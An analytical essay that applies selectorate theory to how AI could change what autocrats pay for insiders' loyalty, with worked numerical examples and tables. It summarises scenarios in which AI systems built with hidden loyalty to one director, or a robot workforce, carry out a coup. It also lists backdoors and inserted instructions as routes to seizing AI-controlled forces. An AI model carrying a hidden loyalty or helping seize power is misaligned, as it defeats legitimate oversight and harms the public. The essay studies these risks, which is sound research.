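Surveillance could help a ruler most by exposing plots among her insiders, but false alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 senior officials, ten of whom are plotting, and flags 90 percent of the plotters and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about fifty loyal officials. A ruler who dismissed everyone flagged would remove all but one of the plotters, but about 85 percent of the people she dismissed would be innocent.

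The remaining officials would notice the dismissals. If each loyal insider has a 5 percent chance of dismissal in every round, the simplified loyalty condition, at δ = 0.9 and with W/S near zero, raises the cost of the coalition from 10 to 14.5 percent of revenue. A ruler might willingly pay that to get rid of nine plotters. But if she also imprisoned or killed the people she dismissed, loyal officials would have less to lose by joining a plot, as in Zeilberger's account of how repression makes insiders doubt the leader. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos argues that AI's false positives and false negatives can generate resistance within authoritarian systems.

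The ruler must also trust whoever runs the system. Its operators learn which ministers are under suspicion and can delete their own names from the list of suspects. *Algorithmic A-Legality* describes an authoritarian state's reliance on a strong and unaccountable security apparatus as both a strength and a weakness. A ruler who replaced ten thousand informers with one monitoring centre would have far fewer people to pay, but the centre's director could deceive her in ways that no single informer could. She could set up a second centre to check the first, but she would then need the loyalty of its director too.

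## What the theory predicts when AI shrinks the coalition

A monitoring director who can deceive his ruler is one more person whose loyalty she has to buy. Under the simplified loyalty condition, she must spend a share (1−δ)/(1−δW/S) of revenue on her insiders. When machines replace some of the people around her, W falls, but S, δ and an insider's chance of keeping his place may change too. Some of these changes would raise that share and others would lower it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not develop the condition with machines in mind. The figures below come from applying it to invented rulers, with δ at 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

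### Fewer insiders, many replacements

Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 insiders from a selectorate of 100,000, and AI takes over the work of 990 of them. Only the remaining ten can now bring her down. The share of revenue she must spend on insiders falls from 10.09 to 10.00 percent. If revenue is 120 million dollars a round, her total bill drops from 12.1 million to 12.0 million, while each remaining insider's pay rises 99-fold, from about 12,000 dollars to 1.2 million.

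She saves almost nothing because a challenger now also needs only ten people and can divide the treasury among them, so the bribe per person grows as fast as the coalition shrinks. Loyalty was already near its cheapest when she had 100 possible replacements for each insider. If AI helps such a ruler by shrinking her coalition, the benefit must come from something other than cheaper loyalty.

A smaller coalition does make her safer from plots and panics. An insider would now be tempted to try to take her place only if the chance of success were at least about one in 90, instead of one in 9,000. If each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deserting for no good reason in any round, this risk raises the price only from 10 to 10.9 percent in the coalition of ten. In the coalition of 1,000, she could not afford to pay enough unless she kept spare insiders.

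AI could also lower the price of insiders' loyalty without replacing any insiders. Von Knebel lists a military advantage that makes coups less likely as one way AI could entrench autocrats. His evidence on armed citizens, drones and surveillance concerns revolts by the public rather than plots by officers. But a ruler must also pay insiders more when a revolution looks likely. If an automated police force cut the chance of a revolution in the next round from 20 to 2 percent, the price of loyalty would fall from 28 to about 12 percent of revenue, even if the ruler kept the same generals.

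### What everyone else loses

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their people largely as a by-product of depending on them. The simplified condition can't test this because it leaves out public goods, but Zeilberger's numerical example includes them. The middle column of the table extends her example to smaller coalitions, using the values of δ and the tax rate that reproduce her results. In the last column, machines instead bring in a fixed revenue of 100,000, roughly what the ruler with 300 insiders collects in taxes.

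| Insiders needed | Public goods if she taxes people's work | Public goods if machines earn the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 352 | 65 |
| 30 | 229 | 5 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 189 | 0 |

As long as the ruler depends on taxes, cutting her coalition from 300 to none reduces public goods by a little under half. She keeps providing the rest because healthy, secure people pay more tax. Once machines earn the revenue, even a ruler with 300 insiders provides less than a fifth as much as before, and one with 30 provides almost nothing. In this example, the public loses far more when the ruler stops needing taxpayers than when she stops needing supporters. With 30 insiders, the switch to machine revenue raises each one's private goods from about 350 to 890 units and the ruler's surplus from 28,000 to 72,000.

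The result depends on what public goods cost. If AI also made them ten times cheaper, a ruler with 30 insiders and machine revenue would provide about 620 units instead of 5, because schools and clinics would then be a cheap way to please the insiders. That effect disappears when she has no insiders to please. The example also leaves out revolts, which might lead her to spend something on the public anyway.

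### When only a few people have access

AI may shrink the selectorate along with the coalition. Forethought notes that many employees of AI companies can now use models with few safety guardrails, some months before the public gets more restricted versions. It expects access to the most capable systems to narrow, partly for security reasons and partly because AI will replace the researchers who need that access for their work. A few executives or senior officials might then be the only people who could install or remove a ruler.

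If a ruler needs the support of ten of the twenty people with access to the systems that keep her in power, loyalty costs her 18.2 percent of revenue, compared with 10 percent when she can choose from a large population. Each supporter receives about 2.2 million dollars a round instead of 1.2 million. So a ruler who shuts most people out of these systems has to pay the few she lets in considerably more.

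The price of loyalty does not keep rising as fewer people have access. If only twelve people have access and a rival would need ten of them, the blocking equilibrium applies. The ruler can stop him by keeping three of them loyal, which costs her 3.9 percent of revenue. The rule for replacing her therefore matters as much as the number of people with access.

A person without access can still be a possible replacement, which is the kind of selectorate member that insiders fear. If access requires only permission, the ruler or a challenger can quickly give it to somebody new, and an insider has as many possible replacements as before. The selectorate shrinks only if the remaining people have something others can't quickly acquire, such as a rare skill, ownership of the computers or the trust of whoever guards them. AI could even widen the pool by letting an ordinary officer do work that used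 to require a specialist. A ruler wants many people to be able to run her systems but very few to do so. If she trained another 80 people who could step in, the price for her ten insiders would fall from 18.2 to 11.0 percent, so the ten have a reason to keep their methods secret.

The dependent new elite that Kaire describes would also matter most when the selectorate is small. An insider who expects nothing from any other ruler costs 10 percent of revenue whatever the size of the selectorate. A ruler with a selectorate of twenty would cut what she pays insiders by nearly half if she replaced independent insiders with dependent ones.

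Twenty people who work on the same systems every day may also know whom a rival among them would keep in the coalition. If so, the ruler could have to pay several times 18 percent.

### Insiders who expect machines to replace them

In the 2002 model, an insider is safe because his leader always prefers the people who like her best. She would rank a machine built to obey her above all of them. Once the machine can do an insider's work, the reason he was safe is gone, and he may see this coming well in advance.

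Suppose a ruler has 100 insiders, who all know that machines will replace 90 of them in the next round but not which 90. If the selectorate is very large, her total spending on insiders settles at the same level after the cut, so each survivor's pay rises tenfold. An insider who values every dollar equally is no worse off, because he has a one-in-ten chance of ten times the pay. If he values money by its square root, as several versions of the model assume, tenfold pay is worth only 3.2 times as much to him, so his future with her is worth about 0.32 of what it was. For that round, the effect is like cutting the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.28.

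The table shows the share of revenue that the leader must spend in the round before she cuts the coalition. The calculation assumes that she chooses whom to drop at random, that the people she drops get nothing, and that insiders expect no lasting place in a challenger's coalition.

| Insiders now | Insiders next round | Share if each dollar is worth the same | Share with the square-root measure |
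|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A sudden cut is therefore much more dangerous to the ruler than a slow one. If insiders dislike risk and a round is a year, replacing 90 of them at once costs her half a year's revenue, while replacing one costs hardly anything. She can repeat the single step many times before it becomes expensive. Only the last insider has to be paid off in full, because he has no future with her.

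How much the leader must pay also depends on whether the insiders know who will be dropped. If the 90 know they will be, each of them wants as much as the challenger offers, so she has to pay them 90 percent of revenue. The other ten would stay for nothing that round, because they expect to be rich in the next. She therefore gains a great deal by keeping the names secret and by persuading each insider that the machines will replace somebody else.

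The ruler gains nothing financially by openly paying off the last insider. She spends an extra 90 percent of revenue in the round he leaves, then saves 10 percent in every later round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those savings are worth exactly that 90 percent. In the model, full automation is therefore attractive mainly to a ruler who can conceal it and replace him without warning. Otherwise, she gains only if she values being free of him for other reasons, such as safety.

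If insiders expect any challenger to replace them as quickly as the current ruler would, the ruler has to match the challenger's whole offer, as in Zeilberger's case of equal uncertainty. Zeilberger doubts that real regimes ever reach this extreme, because insiders always learn something about a ruler from her time in office. That argument is weaker here, because insiders who have served a ruler for years know how she treats people she needs, but can infer little from that about how she will treat them once she no longer needs them.

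### Shorter horizons and faster growth

Rapid change could make insiders care less about later rounds even if no machine threatens their own posts. If δ, the weight they put on the next round, is 0.5, the price of loyalty is about 50 percent of revenue with a large selectorate, and 67 percent if the ruler needs half of the selectorate. An insider whose δ would otherwise be 0.9 acts as if it were 0.5 when he sees a 44 percent chance in each round that a war, a foreign takeover or a new technology will end the arrangement.

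Growth, by contrast, lowers the price of loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that AI will produce explosive growth and leave a smaller fraction of people with a larger fraction of the wealth. If revenue grows by a fraction g per round and insiders share in it, the price with a large selectorate becomes 1−δ(1+g). At δ = 0.5, growth of 50 percent a round halves the price from 50 to 25 percent, and if revenue doubled every round, a token payment would be enough because insiders would lose too much by leaving early.

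Fast technological change could raise growth while shortening some insiders' horizons. Growth makes insiders more loyal only if they expect to be there to enjoy it. An officer who foresees a boom but expects to be dismissed has a short horizon and no share of the growth to offset it, while a colleague who runs the data centres and expects to keep his position may be extremely patient.

### No insiders left

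When the winning coalition, W, shrinks from ten people to one, the ruler still pays 10 percent of revenue. Her single insider receives 12 million dollars a round, about as much as the original thousand received in total. When W falls from one to zero, she pays nothing. In the 2002 game, a challenger can remove the ruler only if fewer than W of the ruler's insiders support her. That is impossible when W is zero, so she is safe in every round, whatever the state of her health or treasury.

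A real ruler would have reached that point only if nobody else could direct her machines. Forethought imagines that the US government puts a director named Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and they build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design, including the drones and tanks that the armed forces then buy. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. The president might have thought that he no longer needed soldiers to agree with him, but he still needed Reeves. In the theory's terms, Reeves was the only member of the president's coalition, and the president had not thought to reward him.

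*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways someone could take over AI-controlled forces, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-warfare. To guard against most of these, the ruler depends on particular people who build, update or inspect the systems. She could have other AI systems do the inspecting, but then she would depend on whoever built those systems.

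*Algorithmic A-Legality* objects that AI lacks honour, commitment and the other motives on which a strong state relies, so that "'machine loyalty' will, in human terms, be no loyalty at all". Selectorate theory relies on self-interest instead of those motives, but a machine lacks that too. It does not want a monopoly or fear losing its place, so the ruler has nothing to offer it in a crisis. If it obeys, that is because of how its developers built it, and the loyalty condition does not cover whether they built it well.

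No ruler is close to this point. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people for coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the burden on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways. The few who command those people are insiders, whose work surveillance technology cannot do.

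If a ruler did end up with no supporters, she could no longer lose any through failing health, and Forethought raises the possibility that AI systems would keep pursuing a coup leader's goals far into the future. The model makes no prediction for that situation, because it has no player left who could choose a successor.

### Would insiders agree?

Until machines have replaced them, insiders can still remove their ruler, so she needs at least their acquiescence. As with a purge, an insider gains only if he keeps his own place. If the coalition is cut from 100 insiders to ten, an insider who values every dollar equally breaks even at a 10 percent chance of staying, while one who uses the square-root measure needs 32 percent. With only ten places left, at most 31 of the 100 can have a chance that high. The other 69 or more should object unless they are overconfident, and in the 2002 game any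 one of them can remove her.

A pension could persuade insiders to accept the cut. With the square-root measure, an average insider would accept it if those who left kept 58 percent of their present pay. This would raise the ruler's spending on insiders by about half, but in this case that spending starts at only 1 percent of revenue. However, those who left would have to rely on the ruler to keep paying them when they could no longer harm her. An insider would do better to ask for the money in advance, or to insist that a body outside the ruler's control hold it.

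Kaire's work on economic reform shows another way to compensate insiders. Mexico's presidents accepted reforms that threatened the ruling party's elite, and made up for it by repressing opposition groups they had long tolerated. Kaire finds that about half of all autocracies followed a similar course after opening their economies. Strong insiders might likewise demand a crackdown on outsiders in return for accepting AI. This would help them less than it helped Mexico's party elite, because repression can hold back rivals who want an insider's place but not a machine that can do his job. Insiders who understand this would ask for control over the machines, such as a rule that no unit moves without the approval of several commanders.

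Insiders might also consent to automation one step at a time. A general gains when machines replace his colonels, because the machines can't refuse his orders, and a minister gains when software replaces a rival department. Each approves of automation below or beside him, but by the time it reaches his own post, the people who might have helped him resist are gone. The earlier calculation suggests that this sequence would also cost the ruler little until only a few insiders remained. She wouldn't need a master plan, since the insiders would bring much of it about themselves.

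A foreign threat could also lead insiders to set aside their doubts. They may accept an army that makes them dispensable if they fear that a rival country would otherwise defeat them, and they would have little time to negotiate guarantees.

### Heads of state, company leaders and juntas

A head of state with a mass party or a rigged electorate already has many possible replacements for her insiders, so shrinking her coalition would save her little on loyalty. The risk to her comes during the transition, when ministers and generals begin to suspect that she will soon be able to do without them. A long-established ruler has the most to lose, since she can pay her insiders less because they trust her to keep them.

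The leader of an AI company is more likely to face a small pool of people with access. His formal selectorate is smaller still, made up of the directors or the shareholders who choose them. People outside the formal selectorate can still affect who leads. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors had the votes, but the company could not run without its staff. If AI systems had already been doing the staff's work, the threat would have mattered little. A company also operates under a state that can arrest its leader or break up the company, so he becomes a ruler in the theory's sense only if he can defy that state. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive whose AI systems have already replaced his employees defies the state by ordering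 his robot workforce to build an army of small drones.

A junta already draws on a small pool, and AI might not shrink it further. Impatience among the officers would hurt the junta more. Keeping twelve officers loyal from a pool of thirty costs 15.6 percent of revenue when their discount factor δ is 0.9 and 62.5 percent when it is 0.5. Automated troops would also upset the balance among officers who have held one another in check with regiments of similar strength. The officer who gained command of the automated units might not need the others, and if the others expected that, they would have reason to act before the units arrived.

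Changes in insiders' pay and behaviour should help to distinguish these situations.

| Change around the ruler | Share of revenue paid to insiders | Behaviour to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer insiders, large pool | almost unchanged, with far more for each | a smaller circle and few signs of alarm |
| Few people with access | rises, to about a fifth | the ruler trains substitutes while insiders guard their skills |
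| Insiders expect replacement | jumps before machines arrive, then falls | insiders move money abroad or demand a veto over the machines |
| Shorter horizons | rises even for those no machine can replace | insiders prefer cash to posts and long concessions |
| No insiders left | collapses | disputes over who can change the machines' instructions |

Pay alone would be a poor guide. Melnick and colleagues found that rewards decline with tenure, so a dictator may be spending less on her supporters simply because she has been in power for a long time. A researcher would have to compare her with leaders of similar tenure who had not bought the same systems. Timing would be more informative. A burst of payments, arrests or attempted coups shortly before an army receives autonomous units would suggest that insiders expected to lose their places, whereas the effects of a general loss of patience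 should be unrelated to the delivery date.

The existing measures would miss much of this. The newer index of coalition size could stay the same while machines replaced every general a dictator depended on. Lists of cabinet ministers would show that a defence minister had been dismissed, but not that an engineer had become more important than him. To find out who still mattered, a researcher would need to know who could give the machines an order that the ruler could not cancel.
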